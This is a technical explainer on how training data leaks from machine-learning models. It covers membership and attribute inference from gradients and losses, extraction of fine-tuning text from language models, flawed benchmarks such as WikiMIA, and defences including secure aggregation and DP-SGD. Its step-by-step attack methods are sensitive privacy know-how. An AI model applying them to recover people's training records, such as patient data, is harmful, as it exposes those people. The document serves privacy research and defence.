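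Suppose that 30% of the men and 11% of the women in a population have high incomes, a correlation of about 0.2, as in Adult. One person's income label is weak evidence of their gender. But a batch of 16 people of the same sex will include about five high incomes if they are men and about two if they are women. Counting the high incomes gives an AUC of 0.91 without using any other part of the gradient. For CelebA, where the correlation is 0.69, counting smiles would be almost perfect. In both cases the attacker learns something about the batch that the client may have wanted to hide. But these results are poor evidence that a network encodes attributes it has no use for. The voice recordings are better evidence, because the AUC was 0.90 even though gender and emotion were almost uncorrelated. The photographs of Melis and colleagues in which race had no relation to gender are also better evidence.

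Some experiments rule out guessing from knowledge of the population, because that knowledge stays fixed during training and cannot explain a score that changes. In one experiment by Melis and colleagues, the model learned to detect young adults in group photographs while the attacker tried to infer whether everyone in a picture was of the same gender. Pictures with this property entered the training at step 500 and stopped at step 1,500, and the score of the attacker's classifier rose and fell accordingly. In another, two people's faces appeared in the training data at different times. The classifier for each person scored highest while that person's face was in the data, and a classifier for a third person, who never appeared, scored low throughout.

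Li and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, in an audit of one attribute. The auditor chooses a record, and someone else tosses a coin to decide whether to leave it unchanged or replace the attribute with a different value drawn at random. The auditor sees the record's gradient after DP-SGD has clipped it and added noise, and measures its distance from the gradient that the original value would give. All the other features are the same in both cases, so they don't help the auditor guess whether the attribute was replaced.

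The audit used the Adult dataset, which has 14 attributes, and a record designed to make changing one attribute as different as possible from changing the whole record. The usual calculation assumes that both changes can alter the gradient by the same amount. The epsilon measured for the attribute was between a 16th and a 26th of the value that calculation gives, so an attribute can be considerably safer than the record it belongs to. The audit covered a single step on a single record, with noise as the attacker's only source of uncertainty, so it did not test attributes that a whole batch shares.

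Diana and colleagues did not compare their attacks with imputation in the same way, but part of their result answers the objection. The attacker had the same background knowledge in the passive and interfering attacks, but accuracy on Louisiana's data rose from 75% to 94% as the model came closer to the client's own best fit. Population patterns cannot explain the extra 19 points. The gain could come from patterns specific to that client's records or from overfitting to individual records, and the experiment does not separate the two.

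### Personal attributes in language-model updates

In work on language models, "attribute inference" often means inferring personal details from text given to a finished model, not from its training data. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it as prompting such a model to guess a writer's age, location or gender from their writing. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) covers both this meaning and the older one, in which an attacker queries a model to fill in the missing parts of partly known training records. It adds that attackers can infer sensitive attributes from fine-tuned language models, including details from medical records and people's locations.

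The two meanings overlap when the attacker can see updates. The attacks on attention layers described earlier recover much of a client's text from its gradients, even when only LoRA's small added matrices are trained. Anyone who recovers the text can then ask a language model about the writer. The reconstruction can contain errors, since a few sentences with some wrong words may still show where someone lives or what illness they have.

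Attackers may be able to infer a person's attributes without recovering the text. An update from one person's device mostly reflects one author's writing, so its training examples share that author's age, gender and native language, and averaging their gradients reinforces the signal from these attributes. Learned inference also takes little compute here, because it requires only gradients at the current parameters, computed on writing by people whose traits the attacker knows. It doesn't require shadow models, which take a lot of compute to train at this scale.

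Some older results on text will not carry over directly to large language models. Melis and colleagues identified who wrote reviews using a small network that trained its own embedding layer, whose gradient revealed which words were in each batch. Clients that fine-tune a large language model may freeze that layer, and *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this stops an attacker from recovering words directly from its gradient. Clients still send updates for the other layers, and that paper uses them to test for membership.

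A service provider can be in a similar position when the customer's device runs the first layers of a language model and the provider runs the rest. *PrivTune* (2025) lists inference from gradients as one threat to this arrangement. The provider observes the gradients over many rounds, assuming that some personal attributes influence them more than others. The paper also warns that the intermediate values the device sends may carry enough meaning to reveal attributes even without the gradients.

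The case that updates to large language models reveal personal traits is thus mostly indirect. It rests on text reconstruction, small text models and the arithmetic of shared attributes. A direct test would also have the label problem from the census data. If women and men in the auxiliary data wrote about different subjects, a classifier could score well by recognising the subject, but it would then do badly on a client whose interests were unusual for their gender.

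## Language models and diffusion models

The gradient tests described so far worked best against networks that had many parameters per training record and trained on each record many times. Developers of large language models, by contrast, usually make about one pass through their data, and a common guideline, called Chinchilla scaling, is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. At that ratio, a model has 20 parameters for a text of 400 tokens, while the DenseNet classifier that Nasr and colleagues attacked had about 500 for each photograph.

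Size also makes the attacks harder to run. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the gradient of one text takes up about 28 GB, and the covariance matrix that GLiR needs would have 6.9 billion rows. Attackers therefore work with summaries, such as the length of the gradient in each layer or the gradient of the last layer alone. They can also use a random projection, which replaces the gradient with a few thousand random combinations of its entries. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

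Reference models are another obstacle. LiRA typically needs dozens of them, trained under the same conditions as the target, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes as prohibitive for large models. A newer attack, RMIA, compares the candidate with many other texts from the same population and needs far fewer reference models. Jebreel and colleagues consider an attack disproportionate if it takes as much compute as training the target, and training even one full-size reference model takes that much.

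### What reference models achieve

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did that computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, to learn whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because the attacks were weak or because there was little membership information to find. This is the study, later retitled, that found texts from later batches easier to detect.

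They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on random halves of a pool of web texts, then ran LiRA on the loss with 128 reference models. Using 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The table shows the results for models trained for one pass over the recommended amount of text.

| Parameters in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
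| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The researchers had expected similar results at every size because the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. They could only suggest reasons for the uneven pattern. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts instead, larger models leaked more.

Training repeatedly on the same data also increased the leak. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. Two passes through half the data, which take the same amount of computation, raised this to 0.744. With 140 million parameters and ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. However, the share of members found at the lowest false-positive rates did not rise with the AUC, and sometimes fell.

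Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, only 713 were members. Half the texts in the pool were members. If only 1 in 10 had been, the same attack would have had a precision of about 22%. Changing the order of the training batches could also change whether the attack classified a given text as a member.

Detecting a text was also much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. For the most exposed of the 713 members, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing those 50 tokens.

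These experiments show roughly what an attacker can learn from the loss of a model with up to a billion parameters. They do not establish whether gradients would reveal more. Current commercial models are also much larger.

### Benchmarks that a classifier can pass without the model

Attacks without reference models had seemed to do better than this. Many researchers tested them on WikiMIA, a benchmark Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia texts about events. Its members date from before the models' training cutoff and its non-members from after it. Shi and colleagues' own attack, which averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, reached an AUC of 0.74 on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

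*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tests five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a randomly selected, held-out test portion. When non-members came from that portion, almost every AUC was below 0.6, except on computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.579 against the largest model. This attack uses the difference between the target model's loss and that of one other language model, which the attacker does not have to train.

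Duan and colleagues then replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles written since August 2023 and kept the model and the members the same. The AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. About 14% of the newer articles' seven-word sequences appeared in the training data, compared with at least a third for the ordinary non-members. The attack was therefore partly detecting when the text was written.

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024), Meeus and colleagues measured how well an attacker could identify members from date and style alone. They trained a simple classifier on word counts to separate members from non-members, without access to the language model.

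| Benchmark | AUC without the model | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Wikipedia events | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA, copyrighted books | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg books, first and last tenth removed | 0.89 | mediæval |
| Academic papers | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| Abstracts of academic papers | 0.60 | training, github |
| Wikipedia articles in the Pile, random split | 0.50 | none |

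On WikiMIA, counting words worked better than the attack that Shi and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. Meeus and colleagues found at least ten newer attacks that researchers had tested on similar data. They ran five of them against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using members and non-members from the Pile's random split, and none did significantly better than guessing.

Filtering a random split can make the members and non-members differ again. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, because a text the model has partly seen is not a clear non-member. On medical papers, this raised the AUC of the loss attack from 0.506 to 0.780. Meeus and colleagues' word counter reached an AUC of 0.783 on the same filtered papers, so the filter alone could account for the improvement.

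Meeus and colleagues recommend tests in which membership is assigned at random. Developers can publish a randomly chosen test portion of their data or insert unique random sequences into it before training, and researchers can fine-tune a model on a random part of a small dataset. For models already released, Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, so that style and subject have little time to change.

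A fair benchmark still has to define what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token with a random one in texts from the training data. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary non-members, the loss attack flagged none of these altered members. The random token raises the model's loss by more than training on the rest of the text lowers it. A writer whose own copy differs slightly from the one in the training data could therefore wrongly conclude that the model wasn't trained on their text.

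Testing many texts together may work better. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these attacks succeed on language models only when the tester has several documents that are either all members or all non-members. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a separation of 0.18 standard deviations between members and non-members. If a publisher tests 100 passages together and the errors are independent, the separation grows to 1.8 and the AUC to 0.90. But real errors are not independent, because passages from one source share a style. Two methods that Meeus and colleagues applied to whole academic papers barely beat guessing.

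### Gradient lengths, layer by layer

Experiments on small models suggested that gradients could in principle reveal more than the loss does. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach of Nasr and colleagues to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The attacker has the model's parameters, along with 10,000 known members of the training set and 10,000 known non-members, each 2,048 tokens long.

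For each text, the attacker computes the gradient and records the sum of the absolute entries, the Euclidean length and the largest absolute entry for each layer. They do the same for the gradient with respect to the text's token embeddings. This reduces billions of numbers to about 450 for the smallest model and 1,170 for the largest. The attacker then trains a logistic regression or a small neural network on these numbers to recognise members.

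Both classifiers had an AUC above 0.7. Against the model with 1 billion parameters, the neural network found 22% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while an attack using only the loss found 0.25%, less than the 0.5% expected from random guessing. The neural network's precision at that threshold would be about 83% if 1 candidate in 10 were a member and 31% if 1 in 100 were. About 1,000 training examples were enough for good results.

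This study takes its members and non-members from the Pile's own training and validation portions, which avoids the main fault of WikiMIA. Meeus and colleagues' word counter scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on samples of the Pile's random split, depending on the source. But that test can detect only differences in vocabulary, and a classifier trained on 20,000 labelled gradients could also pick up small differences in how the two portions were prepared.

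It is also unclear how much of the gain over LiRA comes from gradients. Wang and colleagues tested longer texts and different models than Hayes and colleagues did, and they assumed an attacker who already knew thousands of members. Settling the question would require running both attacks on the same models and texts.

Wang and colleagues also built a version of their attack for models available only through an API. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and earlier work had shown how to recover a model's last layer from these probabilities, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attacker can then compute that layer's gradient in the same coordinates. This version had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69, but identified only about 1% to 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

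### Why fine-tuning leaks more

Fine-tuning removes most of the conditions that protect pretraining data. The dataset is small, the model trains on it last and often several times, and the attacker may be able to download the base model. A model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 texts has 7 million parameters per text.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia and Llama models on 1,000 texts from the Pile for a single epoch. Their attack divides a text's loss under the fine-tuned model by its loss under the original. It needs no gradients, yet it separated members from non-members almost perfectly, even on the model with 70 million parameters. Like LiRA's reference models, the ratio corrects for how hard a text is to predict, but the attacker uses the original model for comparison instead of training new ones. Because the researchers chose the fine-tuning texts themselves, differences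 in date between members and non-members cannot explain the result.

They then tried to extract the texts. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text, generated 20 continuations and kept the one with the best score. The table shows how often that continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Llama, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
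| 1 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.2% |

After one epoch, the attacker could tell which texts the developer had used but could reproduce almost none of them. Two more epochs exposed most of the dataset. An attacker may need only a short opening. After two epochs, given only two tokens, the Llama model assigned a probability above 10% to the exact next 25 tokens for nearly 30% of the texts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on records that begin with the patient's name.

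### One step away from the candidate

Instead of measuring a candidate's gradient, an attacker can use it to change the model and watch the effect. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) make the model slightly worse on a candidate and measure how its internal features shift. Each candidate is a question with an answer, and the attack works as follows:

1. Run the question through the model. Record the loss on the first token of the answer, the model's raw score for that token, and the projection of the last layer's activations onto a fixed random direction.
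2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move the parameters a small step along it, with a learning rate of 0.01, so that the loss rises.
3. Run the question again. Record the same three numbers and the distance that the activations moved.
4. Restore the parameters, and pass the seven numbers to a logistic regression trained on known members and non-members.

For a small step, the approximation behind TracIn gives:

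change in loss ≈ learning rate × |g|²

change in projection ≈ learning rate × g · (gradient of the projection)

Here g is the candidate's gradient, so the change in loss is another measure of its length. Gradient length helped little on image classifiers at low false-positive rates. The change in the projection also depends on the gradient's direction, so it could provide new evidence.

Ranjan and colleagues tested the attack on three models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.9998. The best competing method, which averages over the least likely tokens, had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.90.

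These scores don't show that G-Drift can detect pretraining data. The members were questions and answers on which the researchers had just fine-tuned the models, a setting where a simple loss ratio is already almost perfect. The non-members were facts from after the models' pretraining or questions with wrong answers. A model gives a higher loss to a wrong answer than to a right one whether or not it has trained on the question, so the attack may partly separate true statements from false ones. One of the three sets comes from WikiMIA. Rewriting its texts as questions may have removed some of the dates that reveal membership, but confirming that would require testing a classifier that has no access to the model.

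The researchers' ablation, which removed features one group at a time, strengthens this concern. Without any of the measurements taken after the step, the AUC on WikiMIA fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 for Llama and from 0.9998 to 0.988 for GPT-Neo, so most of the evidence was available before the attack changed the model. Removing the projections, both before and after the step, lowered the AUC most, to 0.904 for Llama. But the projection before the step depends only on the question, so it may reflect only differences between the questions in the two groups.

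The explanation for the drift is also unsettled. Ranjan and colleagues argue in one place that members shift less than non-members and in another that they shift more. On WikiMIA, the average change in the projection, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, was 0.33 for members and 0.51 for non-members. In an example about the location of the Eiffel Tower, it was about 0.99 for a model that had trained on the fact and between 0.05 and 0.09 for one that had not.

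The Eiffel Tower example has the better design, because the question stays the same and only the training differs. Repeating it with hundreds of facts, each randomly included in training or left out, would answer most of the objections. It would also allow a stricter measure of success, since each test set in the paper held only about 100 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate below 1%.

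### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In training, a program mixes a picture with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

loss = |predicted noise − noise|²

The number a falls from near 1 to near 0 over the steps, so a picture has a different loss at each noise level. Early attacks labelled a picture a member if its loss was low. The attacker first had to find the noise level at which members and non-members differed most, and complicated members could still have a higher loss than simple non-members. Carlini and colleagues corrected for each picture's difficulty by running LiRA with 16 shadow models, which takes a lot of computation for large image generators.

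Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, used gradients instead. For one noise level, the gradient is:

gradient = 2 × (predicted noise − noise) × (derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameters)

The gradient is again an error multiplied by a term that depends on the input, so two pictures with the same loss can have very different gradients. The attacker computes gradients at a sample of the noise levels, condenses them and trains a classifier on the result, using a few shadow models. If the model generates pictures from captions, the attacker also needs the caption used with each picture in training.

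Pang and colleagues trained simple diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and a version of Imagen, a text-to-image system, on captioned pictures. Their attack on these models had a success rate close to 100% and an AUC near 1.0. The following year, Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to pretrained language models and got an AUC only a little above 0.7.

The two results come from different kinds of model, but differences in dataset size and repetition probably explain part of the gap. The near-perfect figures therefore have little relevance to a commercial generator trained on a vast collection of pictures. They are more relevant to the case Pang and colleagues describe, in which an artist downloads a public model that imitates their style and checks whether it was trained on their work. Fine-tuning a generator on one artist's pictures repeats a small dataset many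 times.

### Searching for the training text

All these attacks begin with a candidate. An outsider who has only the weights can instead search a large public collection for texts that would explain them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, SELECT. It needs both the fine-tuned model and its base model, both of which many companies publish.

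Subtracting the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned ones gives the total change made by fine-tuning. SELECT looks for texts on which a training step would move the base model in that direction:

1. Collect public texts and, for a classification task, let the fine-tuned model label them.
2. Compute each text's gradient at the base model and at several points on the straight line between the two models. Use only the last layer, and compress the result to 4,096 numbers with a random projection.
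3. Choose texts one at a time so that their combined step points as closely as possible towards the fine-tuned model.

The combination matters because the texts that match best individually tend to be alike. Suppose the model moved by (3, 3), and three texts would produce steps of (4, 0), (4, 0.1) and (0, 3). The first two have the largest dot products with the change, but their sum points almost entirely along the first axis and has a cosine of only 0.72 with the true direction. The sum of the second and third has a cosine of 0.99. The method therefore has to compare directions, but the formula printed in the paper adds up plain dot products, which would always favour the first two.

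Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on 10,000 examples of each task. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the true training data, and trained a new model on the selected passages. The table shows the new model's accuracy.

| Task | Random passages | Best individual matches | SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
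| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The method also helped with ordinary text. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the true data.

The change in weights therefore reveals much about what a model learned to do, but it does not identify the texts the model was trained on. On the news task, Morris and colleagues measured how far the chosen passages were from the true data in meaning. The distance was 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for random passages, compared with 0.685 when they replaced all the chosen passages with true examples. A high match is also not evidence of membership, since none of the passages in the main test were in the training set.

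The choice of collection also limits the result. When the attacker searched film reviews for texts to train a model on news topics, accuracy was only 36%. The researchers also tested collections in which the true training data made up between 10% and 90% of the texts. As that share grew, the chosen texts came closer to the originals and the new model became more accurate. An attacker might therefore be able to find real fine-tuning data that is already public, but would still need a membership test to confirm that any single text was used.

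## Limiting the leak: aggregation, clipping and noise

An attacker can detect a record, or an attribute that a batch shares, when its effect on the update is larger than the variation from other causes. A defender can reduce that effect or increase the variation. Many defences do this well enough to stop the attacks their designers tried, but limiting every possible attack requires adding random noise and capping each record's contribution.

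### Adding up updates in secret

In federated learning, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to improve the shared model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server this sum and hides the individual updates. In the simplest version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 1 for one parameter. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 62. A sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62, B sends 3 − 40 + 62 = 25, and C sends 1 − 17 − 62 = −78. The server learns nothing from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 9, the sum of the three updates.

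With aggregation, an attacker has to detect a patient's record among the records of all the hospitals. If ten hospitals each contribute 100 records to a step, the separation is √10 times smaller than it would be if the attacker saw one hospital's update. A separation of 5 falls to 1.6, and the share of members the attacker finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% drops from 97% to about 7%.

The sum is still exact, so every attack that works on the combined update still works. An attacker can also compare sums from different rounds. If all ten hospitals take part in one round and nine in the next, and the updates change little in between, the difference between the two sums is roughly the missing hospital's update. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz that uses changes in participation to infer the properties of a particular client. Adding up updates can even help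 an attacker infer an attribute that all the records share, as larger batches do.

### Pruning, signs and other defences without a guarantee

Some defences discard part of the gradient before the client sends it. Pruning keeps only the largest entries, for example the top 1%, and sets the rest to zero. With SignSGD, the client sends only the sign of each entry.

Sending fewer bits does not necessarily remove the evidence of membership, because it is spread across many gradient entries. For the idealised gradients used earlier, keeping only the sign of each entry multiplies the separation by √(2/π), or about 0.8. With a batch of 1,000 examples and 25,000 directions, the separation falls from 5 to 4, and the attack still finds 82% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, down from 97%.

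Li and colleagues tested five defences against their learned attack, which inferred gender from updates computed on 16 census records. They considered two attackers, one who did not know about the defence and trained a classifier on ordinary gradients, and one who knew about it and applied it to the training gradients. They measured each attacker's advantage, which is the improvement over always guessing the more common gender, divided by the largest possible improvement.

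Pruning 99% of the entries reduced the unaware attacker's advantage to zero, and so did SignSGD. Against the attacker who knew about the defence, pruning reduced it only from 0.94 to 0.78. A third defence altered each gradient to fool a classifier that the defender had trained to recognise gender. This made the attack stronger, because the alteration depended on the true gender in a fixed way. The attacker who knew the method learned to recognise it and reached a perfect advantage of 1.00.

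Defences for finished models have the same weakness. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli et al., 2026) reviews membership defences for federated learning and finds that most reduce accuracy little or not at all. One of them, HAMP, trains the model to be less confident, then replaces the scores in each answer with scores the model gives to random noise, keeping only the order of the original scores. It lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on average and cut the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% by 94%.

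HAMP does not change the predicted label. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) reran an attack that Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr published in 2024. It queries the model with 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image and records only whether each predicted label is right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 28.5% of the deliberately mislabelled images in HAMP's training data. These images are much easier to detect than average ones, so the result is compatible with HAMP's original figures. It does show, however, that HAMP leaves the most exposed records unprotected. Li and colleagues cite the same 2024 study as evidence that well-tuned DP-SGD protects better than most such defences at similar accuracy.

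### Clipping and noise

Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shorten it to length C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add to every entry of the sum a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ × C.
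5. Divide the result by the expected batch size and move the parameters against it, as in ordinary SGD.

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays the same.

Clipping ensures that one record shifts the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ × C along the direction of that shift. Even an attacker who knows every other record in the batch and subtracts their gradients can get a separation of at most 1/σ from one step. If σ is 1, this attacker finds at most 1.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The number of parameters does not affect this limit, whereas without noise the separation grows with the square root of that number.

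The number of parameters affects how much the noise disrupts training. The program adds noise to every entry of the gradient, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of entries. With a million parameters and both C and σ equal to 1, the noise is about 1,000 long, or about 1 after dividing by a batch size of 1,000. By comparison, the average of 1,000 gradients of length 1 that are all at right angles to each other is only about 0.03 long. Training can still work because real gradients share some directions and the noise partly cancels out over many steps. Larger batches also help, because the program divides the same noise by a larger number.

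In Li and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD reduced the advantage of the attacker who knew about the defense to near zero, but this depended on how the attacker compressed the gradients before training a classifier on them. The table shows the results for inferring gender, with C = 2 and two noise levels. The epsilon is for a single step.

| Epsilon per step | How the attacker compressed the gradient | AUC | Batches found at a 1% false-positive rate |
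|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Largest entry in each block | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 96.9 | 50 principal components | 0.98 | 73% |
| 6.46 | 50 principal components | 0.70 | 5% |

Principal components are the directions in which the gradients vary most. Keeping 50 of them probably helped because the signal is strong in those directions, while the noise is equally strong in every direction. Taking the largest entry in each block tends to pick entries where the noise is large. An AUC of 0.30 is also weak evidence of safety, since an attacker who knew to reverse the ranking would score 0.70.

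Reducing epsilon from 96.9 to 6.46 required 15 times as much noise. Both values are only rough, because the formula Li and colleagues used is proved only for epsilon below 1. The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so it does not directly limit this attack, in which all 16 records in the batch shared the attribute.

In federated learning, the server can add the noise, but then the clients have to trust it with their exact updates. They can avoid this by adding the noise themselves and using secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of their updates to the server. Suppose the sum of 100 hospitals' updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the server saw each update separately, each hospital would have to add that much noise, and the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of 100. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add noise with a standard deviation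 of 1, which gives the required 10 in the sum.

### What epsilon allows an attacker to do

The definition of differential privacy compares the probability of any outcome with and without one record. If we take the outcome to be "the attacker accuses this person", the definition becomes a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^epsilon × false-positive rate + delta

This limit holds for any attack, including future ones, and for anything an attacker can compute from the released model. Swapping the two cases gives a similar lower limit on how often the attacker misses a member. The table combines both limits for a delta of 0.00001.

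| Epsilon | Most members found at a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 3.0% |

With an epsilon of 1, an attacker can almost never be confident that a particular record was in the training data. An epsilon of 8 permits an almost perfect attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and limits the attacker only when false positives must be extremely rare.

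The same limit applies to precision. In the earlier example, where 1 candidate in 100 is a member, 95% precision requires a true-positive rate about 1,900 times the false-positive rate. Ignoring delta, no attack can reach that ratio if epsilon is below about 7.5. When 1 candidate in 10 is a member, the required ratio is 171 and the epsilon threshold is about 5.1.

Epsilon describes the whole training run, and a program called a privacy accountant calculates it from p, σ and the number of steps. The result is much smaller than the sum of the epsilons for each step, because the noise is new at every step and each record enters only some of the batches. The calculation assumes that the training program draws each batch independently, as in step 1. Many training programs instead shuffle the data and work through it in order. If developers still use the formula for independent draws, which Modi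 and colleagues note is common, the resulting epsilon is an estimate rather than a proven limit.

The guarantee also usually covers one record, but one person may have several. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, recommend testing private training on CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. For someone with four images, a guarantee of ε = 2 per image weakens to ε = 8 for the person.

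### Why hiding an attribute takes less noise

Epsilon limits every kind of inference about a record. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates how well an attacker could do at one particular task. The attacker sees every update and knows all the training data except the target record.

For membership, the attacker has to tell which of two candidate records was in the data. Two clipped gradients differ most when they point in opposite directions, which puts them 2C apart. The record enters a fraction p of the steps, so the average difference per step is 2pC, compared with noise of σC. After T steps, the separation is 2p√T/σ. The largest possible advantage is therefore about:

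membership advantage ≤ 2 × Φ(p × √T ÷ σ) − 1

For example, suppose a developer trains for 5,000 steps, each including a given record with probability 0.001, and wants to keep the attacker's success rate below 51%. The formula gives a σ of about 2.8. The formula simplifies the true distribution, which is a mixture of steps with and without the record. When Cherubin and colleagues compared it with an exact accountant, the error was at most 0.01 for σ of at least 1 and up to 50 epochs, but the error was large for smaller σ.

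For attribute inference, the two candidates are the same record with different values of one attribute, so their gradients are usually much closer together than in membership inference. In the one-layer network from earlier, with all weights at zero, changing the second input of the record (2, 1) from 1 to 0 moves the gradient by 0.71. With C = 2, the membership formula allows for a difference of 4. If no record's gradient moved by more than 0.71 when the attribute changed, hiding the attribute would take about a sixth of the noise needed to hide membership.

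Clipping alone does not guarantee such a small difference. Cherubin and colleagues point out that a network could, in principle, have a gradient of length C that reverses direction when the attribute changes, and then hiding the attribute would take as much noise as hiding membership. They therefore measure the difference during training. At each step, the program computes every record's gradient for every possible value of the attribute, clips the gradients and notes the largest difference, R. If R_1 to R_T are the values over the whole run:

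attribute advantage ≤ 2 × Φ(p × √(R_1² + … + R_T²) ÷ (2 × σ × C)) − 1

This takes much longer than ordinary private training when the attribute has many values, such as the 73 ages in a census dataset. An approximation reduced the extra time by about a factor of ten.

The table shows the limits for the most accurate models they trained. Guessing between two equally likely options is right 50% of the time.

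| Data | Model's accuracy | Secret attribute | Limit on membership attack | Limit on attribute attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census (Adult) | 83% | Age | 56% | 53% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 73% | Whether the person bought one product | 57% | 51% |

Li and colleagues' audit of a single attribute is consistent with this difference, since the measured epsilon was far below the value for the whole record. A developer who only needs to hide attributes could therefore add less noise and train a more accurate model. That might suit a census, where taking part is not secret, but not a study of people with one disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis.

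The limits on an attacker's advantage are loose when the false-positive rate is low. In one example, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gave an upper limit of 3.8% on the share of members an attacker could find, while a more exact method gave 1.2%. The measured value of the limit on attribute inference depends on the training data, so publishing it can reveal that a particular record was included.

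### Measuring the leak with canaries

An epsilon from an accountant is an upper limit on the leak. To find out how much a model really leaks, an auditor can attack it. The auditor trains many models, half of them with a canary in the data, and counts how often an attack detects the canary and how often it raises a false alarm. As in the sequential audit by Michel and colleagues, these rates give a lower limit on epsilon, here with delta included:

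epsilon ≥ ln((true-positive rate − delta) ÷ false-positive rate)

The auditor cannot treat the observed error rates as the true ones, because an attack that raised no false alarms in 200 models might raise one in the next. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. At 95% confidence, each error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, so the auditor can conclude only that epsilon is at least about 4. Showing that epsilon is at least 10 this way would take a perfect attack on about 81,000 models of each kind. Researchers therefore often assume that the error rates follow the curve that normally distributed noise would produce, which gives larger estimates of epsilon from fewer models but may not be strictly valid.

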